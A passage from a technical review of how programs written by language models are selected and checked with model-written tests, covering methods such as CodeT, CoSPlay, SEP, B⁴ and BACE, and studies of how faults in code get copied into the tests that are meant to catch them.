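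The last column below is approximate because it is calculated from the other figures, which are rounded. LBPP is a set of 161 handwritten Python problems.

| Benchmark | Model | Valid tests before filter (%) | Valid tests after filter (%) | Share of valid tests kept (%) | Share of invalid tests removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | GPT-5-mini | 72 | 86 | 95 | 60 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Qwen3-Coder | 76 | 91 | 91 | 71 |
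| BigCodeBench-Hard | Gemma | 51 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| LBPP | GPT-5-mini | 77 | 84 | 96 | 39 |
| LBPP | Qwen3-Coder | 73 | 88 | 93 | 66 |
| LBPP | Gemma | 53 | 84 | 89 | 81 |

The filter made every set of tests more reliable, but the mutation score, which is the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests detect, fell by at most two percentage points.

However, the filter removed far more of Gemma's invalid tests than of GPT-5-mini's. Gemma is the weakest of the three models, and many of its invalid tests may be careless slips that its chosen program doesn't share. On LBPP, about 60% of GPT-5-mini's invalid tests agreed with its chosen program. A stronger model may make fewer slips, so that a larger share of its remaining errors are misreadings that affect both programs and tests. The data don't prove this explanation, because the filter's results also depend on how often each model's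 chosen program is correct.

The filter makes errors only on tasks where the chosen program is wrong or at least differs from the reference solution. A program that behaves like the reference passes every valid test and fails every invalid one, so the filter keeps and discards the right tests. When the program is wrong, the filter keeps the tests that share its mistake and discards the valid tests that would have exposed it, so the program passes every test that remains.

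Taherkhani and colleagues argue that a test for behaviour nobody requested will probably fail, because the self-checked programs follow the description closely. But the same model reads the same description each time, and they acknowledge that their method could fail if the model produces several wrong outputs that agree with each other. When they left out the self-checking step, the proportion of kept tests that were valid stayed the same in four of the six comparisons and never changed by more than three percentage points. The step mainly helped to keep more of the valid tests.

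### Rewriting tests that look suspicious

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, try to break up false agreements before choosing a program. They start with 16 programs and 16 tests. For each test input, the model works out the expected output four times, and the test goes into the pool only if at least three of the answers match. CoSPlay then repeats four steps for up to five rounds:

1. Replace any program that fails every test.
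2. Find the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring tests that no program passes. Show the model this test and the programs that pass it, and ask for a new test that avoids the same agreement.
3. Find the test that the most programs pass, ignoring tests that all of them pass. Have the model repair the programs that fail it.
4. Replace the tests that all programs pass or all programs fail.

At the end, CoSPlay chooses the program that passes the most tests and uses output clustering to break ties.

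On four sets of difficult problems, the procedure raised the accuracy of tests written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 14.6% to 78.3%. The share of problems solved was 33.2%, compared with 22.1% for ordinary pass counting and 22.9% for CodeT with the original tests.

Hu and colleagues also work out when pass counting can be expected to help at all. Let *p* be the share of tests that are valid. As in the previous section, let *b* be the chance that a wrong program passes a valid test, and let *w* be the chance that it passes an invalid one. A correct program passes a share *p* of the tests, and a wrong program passes *bp* + *w*(1 − *p*) on average. The correct program does better if

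*p* > *w* / (1 − *b* + *w*)

With *b* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.1, more than 16.7% of the tests must be valid, which is slightly above the 14.6% the small model started with. These values are only illustrative, but they show how a weak model's tests can be invalid too often for selection to work.

A shared misreading makes *w* large, which raises the share of tests that must be valid. If the wrong program passes every invalid test, *w* is 1, and more than two-thirds of the tests must be valid. The average share of valid tests across many tasks can look high enough even when the share for tasks with a shared misreading is well below their own threshold.

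The rule for finding suspicious tests has a related weakness because it looks only for agreement within a minority. In the addition example, CoSPlay would rewrite test 5, which is invalid and which only program 3 passes. If there were two more copies of program 3, three programs would pass test 5. Test 1 would then have the fewest passes, with only the two correct programs passing it, so CoSPlay would rewrite test 1, the only test that program 3 and its copies fail. A misreading that most of the programs share therefore looks trustworthy under this rule, and step 3 could even "repair" correct programs to match it. Hu and colleagues describe the rule as a practical proxy and don't assume that the test it picks is wrong.

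Repeatedly updating the tests, which includes steps 2 and 4, added less than two percentage points on a smaller sample of 200 problems. The full procedure solved 37.2% of them, compared with 34.2% without the vote on expected outputs and 32.5% without either the vote or the updating. The version without either component still did much better than ordinary pass counting with 16 programs and 16 tests (26.5%), so most of the gain came from elsewhere, such as having the model first think through different solutions and their likely weak points. The full procedure used about 28 times as many tokens as pass counting. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, the score rose only from 65.7% to 68.2%.

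### Comparing programs without generated tests

Test inputs can miss a difference between two programs, as the six-entry list did for `sort_array`. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*. Their method, SEP, uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and records the conditions for taking each path through the code. A solver then searches for an input on which two programs behave differently.

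In one example, ten programs pass all of a problem's public tests. The solver finds that the first two differ on the list `[0, 0, -1]`, for which one returns 0 and the other returns 1. After further comparisons, SEP has sorted the programs into four groups. It picks a program from the largest group, which contains seven programs, all correct. SEP treats two programs as equivalent if the solver finds no difference within 15 seconds, so it can still group a wrong program with a correct one.

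Cho and colleagues used CodeT as a baseline in tests of seven models with between 4 and 20 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten programs per problem. These are the averages across the models:

| Method | HumanEval+ (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 75.4 | 56.5 |
| CodeT | 79.3 | 61.1 |
| SEP without the public examples | 78.1 | 60.7 |
| SEP | 82.6 | 64.7 |
| At least one of the ten programs correct | 87.3 | 70.4 |

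Four years after its publication, CodeT still raised scores by an average of about four points on each benchmark. The gain varied a lot between models. On LiveCodeBench, CodeT raised Phi-4-reasoning's score from 73.3% to 83.4%, but Qwen3-14B's only from 83.0% to 83.2%.

SEP did better than CodeT overall, but its advantage depended on filtering the programs before symbolic execution. SEP runs each program on the examples in the problem statement and discards any program that fails. Without this filter, SEP scored slightly below CodeT on both benchmarks. Cho and colleagues don't describe giving CodeT the same filter, so the comparison doesn't show that symbolic grouping is better than grouping by generated tests.

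The filter also reduced the number of cases in which wrong programs dominated the largest group. Among problems with at least two correct programs, such cases fell from 64 to 35 on HumanEval+ and from 151 to 78 on LiveCodeBench. The solver can show that two programs differ, but not which one does what the task requires. The public examples can sometimes settle that because their expected outputs come from the person who set the problem.

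## What better statistics can and cannot recover from the pass matrix

CodeT multiplies two counts, and taking the cube root of one of them instead of the square root can change which program it returns. A more careful calculation might extract more information from the same passes and failures.

### The model behind B⁴

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B⁴*, treat selection as a problem in Bayesian statistics. Every program is either correct or wrong, and every test is either valid or invalid, but a selection method can see only who passes what. Their model has three rules:

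- All correct programs behave identically, passing every valid test and failing every invalid one.
- A wrong program passes each valid test with probability *b*.
- A wrong program passes each invalid test with probability *w*.

Two more unknowns are *c*, the share of programs that are correct, and *p*, the share of tests that are valid. Nobody knows these four rates for a new task, so B⁴ averages over all their possible values, using weights called priors that favor the values that seem likely in advance.

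To score a consensus set, B⁴ supposes that the set's programs are the only correct ones and that the tests they pass are the only valid ones. It then works out how well this guess fits the priors and the rest of the matrix:

score = B(*s* + *α*, *N* − *s* + 1) × B(*t* + *α*, *M* − *t* + 1) × B(*u* + 1, *U* − *u* + 1) × B(*v* + 1, *V* − *v* + *β*)

The set contains *s* of the *N* programs and *t* of the *M* tests. If the guess is right, the other programs must be wrong. They pass *u* of their *U* runs on valid tests and *v* of their *V* runs on invalid ones. The method is named after its four Beta functions. The Beta function B(*x*, *y*) is the integral of *r*^(*x*−1) (1 − *r*)^(*y*−1) over all rates *r* from 0 to 1.

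*α* and *β* set the priors. A large *α* favours large consensus sets, much as CodeT does. A large *β* penalises any guess under which wrong programs often pass invalid tests. With both at 10, the correct pair in the previous section's four-by-five example scores about ten times as high as program 3. Adding the second copy of program 3, which made CodeT switch to the wrong set, makes B⁴ switch too, with the wrong set scoring about 38 times as high as the correct one.

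### Where false agreement enters the model

The rate *w* is the only part of the model that can account for false agreement. Chen, Hong and colleagues expected *w* to be low, because a wrong program has to match a test's particular error to pass. They measured *w* and *b* on HumanEval with five models. Most values of *w* were close to zero, while *b* varied widely between tasks. They therefore gave all values of *b* equal weight and set *β* between 10⁴ and 10⁶.

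Taken literally, these priors are extreme. With *β* at 10⁴, *w* averages about 1 in 10,000, but the researchers used 0.1 in their simulations after measuring data from the model CodeGen. Setting *α* to 1,000 implies that about 99.9% of programs are correct, even on problems where most are wrong. The priors seem to work as tuned penalties rather than realistic beliefs.

The larger difficulty is that the model treats passes as independent. Suppose ten programs are wrong and ten tests are invalid. Five of the programs share a misreading with all ten tests and pass them all, while the other five pass none. Half of the 100 runs pass, so *w* is 0.5. If the runs were independent and each had a 0.5 chance of passing, the probability that the first five programs would pass all 50 of their runs would be about 1 in 10¹⁵.

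The model cannot represent that common cause. Under the model, a solid block of programs and tests that agree is either correct or an enormous coincidence, so correctness gets the higher probability. If all the wrong programs shared the misreading, a *w* close to 1 would fit the block, but the prior almost rules out such values.

Chen, Hong and colleagues note that two wrong programs with similar structures and errors may pass the same tests, and they leave this dependence to future research. They also say that *w* can rise when a model misinterprets a problem, but argue that the benefits of assuming a low *w* clearly outweigh this limitation.

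### When the simpler methods work, and what B⁴ gains

Under the same model, the chance that pass counting picks a correct program approaches 100% as the number of valid tests grows, provided that *b* is below 1. But if the tests stay fixed and the number of wrong programs grows, that chance falls towards zero, because eventually some wrong program passes more tests than the correct ones by luck.

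CodeT benefits from extra programs if enough of them are correct. With a fixed set of tests and many programs, it prefers the correct set to a given wrong one when

(share of programs in the correct set) × (tests they pass) > (share in the wrong set) × (tests they pass)

If the inequality points the other way, more programs make CodeT more certain to fail.

Under the independence assumption, a wrong set that fails the valid tests almost never grows large. With the rates from the researchers' simulations (*c* = 0.2, *b* = 0.4, *w* = 0.1) and ten tests, five valid and five sharing a misreading, only about one program in 1.6 million would pass exactly the five misread tests. But in CodeT's results for `minSubArraySum`, the winning wrong set contained 16 programs. The inequality still holds when programs share a misreading, but the model badly underestimates its right-hand side.

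Despite this, B⁴ usually selects better than CodeT. Chen, Hong and colleagues excluded problems for which all or none of the programs were correct, since selection makes no difference there. On the rest, B⁴'s average pass rate was 6.1% to 7.5% higher than CodeT's in relative terms, depending on *β*. On hard problems, where fewer than half of the programs were correct, the improvement was 10.1% to 12.0%. The table gives pass rates on hard problems for code-davinci-002, with *β* at 10⁵:

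| Benchmark | Random program (%) | Most tests passed (%) | CodeT (%) | B⁴ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 19.2 | 43.2 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| MBPP | 23.9 | 46.4 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| APPS, introductory | 17.6 | 29.5 | 41.6 | 47.6 |
| APPS, interview | 11.2 | 22.4 | 30.6 | 35.5 |
| APPS, competition | 7.0 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 24.0 |

The competition row is the most favourable to B⁴, with a relative gain of 50%. On HumanEval's hard problems with DeepSeek-Coder, however, B⁴ gave 31.3% at two of its three settings, while picking the largest group of programs that passed the same tests gave 35.0%.

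A much simpler rule can do as well. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, distinguish "hard" from "soft" counts. A hard count credits a program only if it passes every test in a suite, while a soft count uses the share of tests it passes.

They prove a related result for measuring how similarly two programs behave. With *m* test suites, the signal-to-noise ratio of the soft measure (the square of its mean divided by its variance) is at least *m*² times that of the hard measure, which requires agreement on every test. For ten suites, it is at least 100 times as large.

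Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, then wrote ten programs and ten test suites per task. LeetCodeDataset contains programming puzzles, and QiskitHumanEvalSim contains quantum programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Random program (%) | B⁴ (%) | Soft pass count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 27.4 | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 18.6 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim | 52.7 | 60.6 | 63.2 |

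This fits the analysis of pass counting in *B⁴*, since a lucky result is less likely among ten programs than among a hundred. The soft count did better than the hard count mostly because it was less noisy. On the Qiskit tasks, the hard count tracked correctness slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.73 against 0.70), but it varied far more from one sample of tests to another.

### One matrix, two possible answers

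Reducing noise helps only if the matrix contains the information needed to identify the correct programs. For example, four programs for `sort_array` might split evenly between two readings of the task. Programs 1 and 2 add the first entry to the last, while programs 3 and 4 add up the whole list. Two tests come from each reading, and the readings give different orders on every test input.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
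|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first plus last) | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 2 (first plus last) | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 3 (whole list) | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 4 (whole list) | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Two people could write the same task description when one wants the first entry plus the last and the other wants the whole list. The model can then write the same programs and tests for both, and the interpreter will return the same matrix. Programs 1 and 2 are correct for one person, and programs 3 and 4 for the other. If a rule selects a program using only the matrix, its chances of success for the two people add up to at most 100%. A coin toss between the two pairs gives each person 50%.

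Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different underlying facts produce the same data, so no calculation on the data can distinguish them. Here B⁴ gives the two sets equal scores, as any fair rule would.

Breaking the symmetry doesn't remove the problem. If the model writes one more program that adds up the whole list, B⁴ favors the whole-list set by about 45 to 1 (with *α* and *β* at 10), yet the two people could still have sent the same description and received this new matrix. The extra program shows that the model is somewhat more likely to produce one reading, and the prior turns that into confidence that the reading is correct.

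Such a prior can be sensible. The unanimous answers in *LLMs as a Jury* were usually correct, but the researchers learned this by checking them against benchmark tests and could not have learned it from the agreement alone.

Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, gives a version of the argument inside B⁴'s own model, with all its independence assumptions intact. Two sets of rates produce the same pattern of results on two tests:

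| | Both tests valid | Both tests invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 96% | about 1% |
| Chance that a wrong program passes each test | 50% | about 99% |
| Programs that pass both tests | 97% | 97% |
| Programs that pass only test 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Programs that pass only test 2 | 1% | 1% |
| Programs that pass neither test | 1% | 1% |
| Best choice | One that passes both | One that passes neither |

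In the right-hand column, nearly every program is wrong in a way that both tests accept, as if the model almost always misread the task. Any rule's success rates in the two situations add up to at most 99%, rather than 100%, because a few wrong programs end up in the correct group by luck. More programs don't help, because the percentages stay the same.

B⁴'s default prior strongly favours the left-hand column because the right-hand one needs *w* to be about 0.99. Cai also shows that with enough programs the data outweigh this prior and B⁴ starts choosing programs that pass neither test, which is right in one situation and wrong in the other. In a version where 99.9% of the programs are correct, this switch first happens at about four billion programs, so it does not matter in practice.

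### Exact inference changes almost nothing

As a shortcut, B⁴ assumes that a whole consensus set is correct. Under its own model, though, a set can contain two correct programs and a wrong one that happened to pass the same tests. The probability that a given program is correct is a sum over every possible number of correct programs in its set. Cai derived an exact formula for this sum and checked whether using it would change B⁴'s selections.

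The first collection had 807 pass matrices: 497 from tasks in software repositories, 155 from CodeT's function-writing tasks, and the same 155 again with only the tests that a reference solution passed. Cai then fixed the procedure and applied it to 1,345 newer snapshots from CoSPlay, each with 16 programs. The 80 other priors come from a training method that recalibrates B⁴ as its models change.

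| Data | Priors | Comparisons | Changed selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 807 matrices | 3 default settings | 2,421 | 0 |
| 807 matrices | 80 settings | 64,560 | 67 |
| 1,345 snapshots | 3 default settings | 4,035 | 0 |
| 1,345 snapshots | 80 settings | 107,600 | 85 |

Only nine of the 85 changes in the last row affected the chance of picking a program that passed the held-out tests. Four raised it and five lowered it. For each of the 80 priors, the average effect was between −0.074 and +0.045 percentage points.

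These averages include 774 snapshots in which no program passed the held-out tests, so no selection method could have succeeded on them. Without those snapshots, the range is still only −0.175 to +0.105 points.

Cai proves a limit on how far the exact calculation can raise a set's score. With 16 programs and the default priors, that limit is about 7%, and the leading set usually wins by much more, which explains the default result. All 85 changes occurred with weaker priors, where *α* was 100 or less.

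The snapshots also cast doubt on B⁴'s first rule, that correct programs pass exactly the same tests. In 156 of the 571 snapshots with at least one apparently correct program, two or more such programs got different results on the generated tests. Some of these programs may be wrong, because the held-out sets contained only one to eight tests. Cai's result concerns how B⁴ calculates, and exact arithmetic can't correct errors caused by a model that doesn't fit the programs.

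### More rounds of feedback

A developer could also collect more data by sending the test results back to the model and asking for new programs and tests. Menet and colleagues analyse this loop by splitting a program's quality into a part that running the code can reveal, such as how a library behaves, and a hidden part, which is whether the program and its tests match what the author wanted. In simplified form, their upper limit on the average shortfall from the best possible result after *T* rounds is

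*K* / √*T* + Δ

*K* depends on how much the model can still learn from running code, and this term shrinks with more rounds. Δ, which the paper calls the irreducible regret, comes from ambiguity in the task description and stays the same. The formula assumes that the model chooses its next attempt in a particular statistically sensible way, which the paper describes as a stylised account of real models.

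They estimated Δ by giving Qwen3-235B ten rounds of feedback, either from the benchmark's own tests or from tests that it wrote itself.

| Benchmark | First round, own tests (%) | Tenth round, own tests (%) | Tenth round, benchmark's tests (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 33.4 | 33.1 | 63.8 | 30.7 |
| QiskitHumanEvalSim | 53.0 | 56.2 | 72.3 | 16.1 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 24.7 | 72.1 | 72.1 | about 0 |

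Ten rounds with its own tests did not improve the model's score on BigCodeBench-Hard but raised it by 47 points on LeetCodeDataset, where the task descriptions usually include worked examples. A similar comparison using the model MiniMax M2.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, showed a gap of 5.3 points.

The gaps probably overstate ambiguity. The benchmark's tests supplied both the feedback and the final score, so the model could fit its programs to those tests. The gaps also depend on how well a model writes tests. GPT-OSS-120b and MiniMax-M2.1 hardly improved with their own tests on any of the three benchmarks, although they read the same descriptions.

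A more direct experiment suggests that examples help. Menet and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro add a plain-language description of the hidden tests, including any input-output examples, to each Qiskit task. The gain over ten rounds with self-written tests rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

They also propose estimating Δ without known answers, by checking how often a model's latest programs disagree with each other. This gave 27.1 points on BigCodeBench-Hard and 11.7 on the Qiskit tasks, fairly close to the gaps in the table. The system could ask the user what the task means when the estimate is high. But if a model misreads a task the same way every time, its programs agree and the estimate is zero, so the system doesn't ask.

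### Anchoring beliefs on public examples

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate the accuracy of several diagnostic tests without a definitive test for the disease. They can infer the accuracies from how often the tests agree, if the tests make independent errors. When that assumption fails, the estimates "clearly have no basis", according to *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007).

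*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) examined how much such estimates depend on the assumed relationship between the tests' errors. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, the choice of assumption matters, but the data can almost never show which one is right. In follow-up work, the estimates became insensitive to that choice when even a small percentage of patients had definitive results. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) explains that known answers help because they let researchers measure each source's accuracy directly, and a hidden dependence between sources doesn't distort that measurement.

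BACE, the method by Silva and Perera, uses the public examples in a problem statement as anchors. It keeps a population of programs and a population of tests, and gives each member a belief, an estimated probability that it is correct. Generated programs and tests start at 20%. The public examples start at almost 100%, and BACE never revises that belief.

The beliefs determine how much each result counts. If BACE applies its updates at full strength, passing a public example multiplies a program's odds of being correct by 5, and failing one reduces the belief that it is correct to zero. Passing a generated test whose believed chance of being correct is still 20% multiplies the program's odds by only 1.17, and failing it multiplies them by 0.95.

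In each generation, BACE updates its beliefs about the programs using the anchors, then its beliefs about the tests using those programs, and then its beliefs about the programs again using the generated tests. If BACE's belief that a program is correct is below about 5%, a pass by that program counts against the test. This makes it harder for wrong programs and wrong tests to make each other look correct.

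Silva and Perera compared BACE with CodeSIM, a system that reasons from the public examples and writes no tests, on the 80 LiveCodeBench problems they used to test AgentCoder. BACE solved 72.5% against 67.5% with GPT-OSS-120b, 66.7% against 64.2% with GPT-5-Mini, and 29.6% against 24.2% with a small Qwen model. On the 37 hard problems, they also added parts of the method one at a time with GPT-OSS-120b:

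| Method | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 26.1 |
| Select using public examples | 29.7 |
| Select using public examples and generated tests | 33.3 |
| Evolve programs using public examples | 41.4 |
| Evolve programs using public examples and fixed generated tests | 44.1 |
| Evolve both programs and tests (full BACE) | 49.6 |

Generated tests helped at each stage, but the scores with evolution varied by about 4 to 8 points between runs, so the gain from each individual step is uncertain. Every version after the first used the public examples, so the experiment doesn't measure what anchoring contributes. Silva and Perera leave evolution without anchors to future work.

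BACE also looks for inputs on which two apparently equivalent programs differ. It turns each program's output into the expected output of a new test, so the two tests contradict each other, and then uses its belief updates to choose between them. If both programs pass every public example, that choice depends on the generated tests and on how many other programs produce each output.

In the original `sort_array` examples, belief in a program depends heavily on which examples the author includes. The seven-entry list would reduce belief in the misread program to zero. The other three examples alone would raise it from 20% to 97%, the same increase as for the correct program.

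## How errors in the code get copied into the tests

A program and its tests can share an error even if the model understood the task perfectly. The model often bases the tests on the program as well as the task description, so a slip in the program can end up in the tests.

### Three routes from behaviour to expected output

A shop charges 5 for delivery but delivers free on orders of 50 or more. A model writes this function:

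```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total > 50: return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison should be `>=`. The function is wrong only when the total is exactly 50, and then it returns 5 instead of 0. That 5 can become an expected output in three common ways.

A model that can see the code when it writes tests may take `total > 50` as the rule and write `assert delivery_fee(50) == 5`. It may also notice that the code conflicts with the description and write 0 as the expected fee, so only some errors get copied this way. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, found that 75% of the model-based methods for generating oracles put the program in the prompt, while 30% included a specification and 20% included documentation.

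A tool may also record the program's own output as the expected result, which automated test generators such as EvoSuite for Java usually do. For the input 50, it records 5. This method copies every error that the chosen inputs trigger.

The third route is to edit failing tests until they pass. A model that has read only the description may correctly write `assert delivery_fee(50) == 0`. The test fails because the code wrongly returns 5, but a repair loop edits the test instead of the code, and changing 0 to 5 makes it pass. MockMill, the tool in *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026), repeats such repairs until all tests pass or it runs out of attempts. *KTester* (2025) has a repair step that corrects "incorrect assertions" using feedback from failing tests.

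Other tools delete failing tests, so a total of 50 has no test rather than a wrong one. This is reasonable because *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that about half of the generated tests failed, probably in most cases because their expected outputs were wrong. But deleting every failing test also deletes any that has found a fault.

All three routes can produce the invalid test `assert delivery_fee(50) == 5`. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey, warned that such tests hinder repairs because they fail once somebody fixes the fault.

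### When the test writer sees the code

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) examined in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* whether models follow what a program does or what it should do. They showed models a correct assertion, either with the original Java code or with a version containing a small planted fault, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The right answer was yes in both cases.

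With the whole class and its documentation in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions when shown the original code and 47% when shown the faulty code. GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, fell from 92% to 65%. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy did not change the pattern. GPT-4o-mini also used names to infer what the code should do. Its accuracy fell by up to 15 points when the researchers replaced descriptive test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var1`.

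*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* studied 318 Java methods that had real bugs, along with a fixed version of each. Eleven models wrote tests from both the buggy and fixed versions, and two of the models did this both with and without reasoning.

| Code in the prompt | Tests that assert the bug (%) | Tests that expose the bug (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy version | 3.8 | 3.0 |
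| Fixed version | 0.5 | 8.5 |

These percentages look small because most tests never reach the bug. On average, the buggy code led to at least one test asserting the bug for 62 of the 318 methods, and to at least one test exposing it for 45.

Models that were better at exposing bugs when given the fixed code also tended to write tests that expected the buggy behaviour more often when given the buggy code (the two rates had a correlation of 0.72). This may be because a model that understands code well also reproduces its faulty behaviour more accurately.

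To fix this, the researchers had the model look for mistakes in the method, describe what the method should do, and then write tests from that description without the code. This cut the share of tests that asserted the buggy behavior to 1.9% and raised the share that exposed it to 5.0%. Removing the code was essential, since adding a simpler description while leaving the code in the prompt gave shares of 3.8% and 3.2%, almost the same as with the code alone.

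### Tests written before and after faulty code

Coding assistants often write a program and then its tests in one conversation. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how this affects the tests. They had five models write ten programs for each task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. They excluded programs that crashed and kept those that gave wrong answers on at least one, but no more than half, of the benchmark's tests. If several programs remained for a task, they used the one that failed the fewest tests, so the faults were fairly hard to find.

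The models then wrote tests under four conditions:

- from the task description alone
- from the description and the faulty program
- from the faulty program alone
- in the same conversation as the program, with the faulty program inserted as the model's own earlier answer

The first three conditions each used a fresh conversation. The models were allowed to repair tests that didn't compile but not to edit tests in response to failures, so the experiment excluded cases where a model copies an error from the code into a test by changing the test to make it pass.

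Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Adding the program to the description lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average, and replacing the description with the program lowered it by 15.1. When a model was given the code, including the description as well raised detection by only about two points, a difference that was not statistically significant for any model.

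Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three prompting methods in which the model saw the code. In one, it summarised the code first. In chain-of-thought, it reasoned about the expected behaviour before writing tests, and in chain-of-verification, it drafted the tests and then checked them by answering questions. The table gives the loss in detection, in percentage points, compared with tests written from the description alone.

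| Model | Code added | Summary | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Average of the rows | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

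None of the prompting methods restored the loss. (The paper's own summary gives slightly lower averages for chain-of-thought, 13.4, and for the same conversation, 11.7.)

Neither the number of tests nor line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, explains the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set detected more faults. Coverage for GPT-4.1-mini was 98.1% without the code and 98.0% with it, but adding the code lowered detection by 18 points. Tests with totals of 20 and 80 execute every line of `delivery_fee` without exposing the fault. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also found that coverage is a poor predictor of whether tests written from buggy code will expose the bug.

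### Triggering a fault and detecting it

Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the value it checks differs between the faulty program and the reference solution, whatever value the test expects. To detect the fault, the test must also fail on the faulty program and pass on the reference solution.

| Test | Faulty program | Correct program | Triggers the fault | Detects the fault |
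|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delivery_fee(80) == 0` | pass | pass | no | no |
| `delivery_fee(50) == 0` | fail | pass | yes | yes |
| `delivery_fee(50) == 5` | pass | fail | yes | no |
| `delivery_fee(50) == 3` | fail | fail | yes | no |

Tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. Models that saw the code were often better at finding inputs that reached the fault, but their tests detected it less often, most likely because more of those tests expected the wrong value. The study did not check expected outputs directly, but test counts, coverage and triggering do not account for the gap.

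Even the tests written from the description alone missed about three-quarters of the faults. The same model had written the faulty program from the same description, so it may have misread the description the same way both times, which a fresh conversation doesn't necessarily prevent. The tests may have missed other faults because they didn't include the inputs that trigger them.

On MBPP, tests written from three deliberately degraded versions of the descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written with the code in view.

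Every program in the experiment was faulty, so the experiment can't show what a test writer loses by not seeing a correct one. Nearly correct code does seem to help. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), the accuracy of tests on HumanEval rose from 75.7% to 78.1% as the incorrect programs in the prompt became more similar to correct ones. But a developer doesn't know in advance how close the model's program is to a correct one.

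### Copied faults in a project's history

A copied error can outlast the conversation that produced it, because developers keep tests and rerun them after every change. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, simulated this with 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) that developers had merged into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects.

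They planted 60,780 small faults in or near the changed code, for example by replacing one comparison with another. They then discarded faults that the project's own tests caught and faults that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not expose in eight attempts with the correct code available. The remaining faults would have passed the project's tests, but some other test could detect them.

For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it, and the difference between them. It had up to six turns to write a test that passed and covered the changed lines. The researchers also kept tests that still failed after the last turn, which existing tools would reject. They ran every test on the faulty code and on the original, which they treated as correct.

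| Class of test | Faulty code | Original code | SciPy (%) | Qiskit (%) | pandas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fail | pass | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Fault-enforcing | pass | fail | 16.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Weak | pass | pass | 64.6 | 69.5 | 41.4 |
| Fails on both | fail | fail | 15.9 | 19.7 | 37.0 |

Fault-enforcing tests were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. Requiring tests to pass contributes to this gap. Any test that passes on the faulty code is either weak or fault-enforcing, so a tool with this requirement would have discarded every fault-revealing test in the table.

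In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, which made the function raise an error under its default settings. The generated test asserted that the function should raise this error. A developer who read the test would probably question it, but the simulation assumes that nobody does.

Charoosaei and colleagues then put each fault back into the code after every later pull request and ran its fault-enforcing test again. By the end of the history, between 83% and 91% of these tests still passed only on the faulty version. Most of the others no longer did, because developers had rewritten the faulty lines. This is unsurprising, since a test's result won't change while the code it checks behaves the same way.

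More worryingly, the projects' own tests rarely caught the faults later. They caught 36% of the fault-enforcing cases in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. In a further simulation, faults from successive pull requests built up in one codebase, up to 24 at a time. At the end, generated tests still enforced between 83% and 92% of them.

The exact rates may not hold for real bugs or stronger models, because the faults were artificial and one small model wrote all the tests. The rates also varied a lot between pull requests. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the share of fault-enforcing tests runs from 8% to 26%. But in all three projects, the interval for fault-enforcing tests lies entirely above the one for fault-revealing tests.

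### How Nexus uses a generated program

Running generated code can also make expected outputs more accurate, because models often make mistakes in long calculations that an interpreter can do exactly. Nexus, the method by Huang and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. The model drafts an expected output for each test input.
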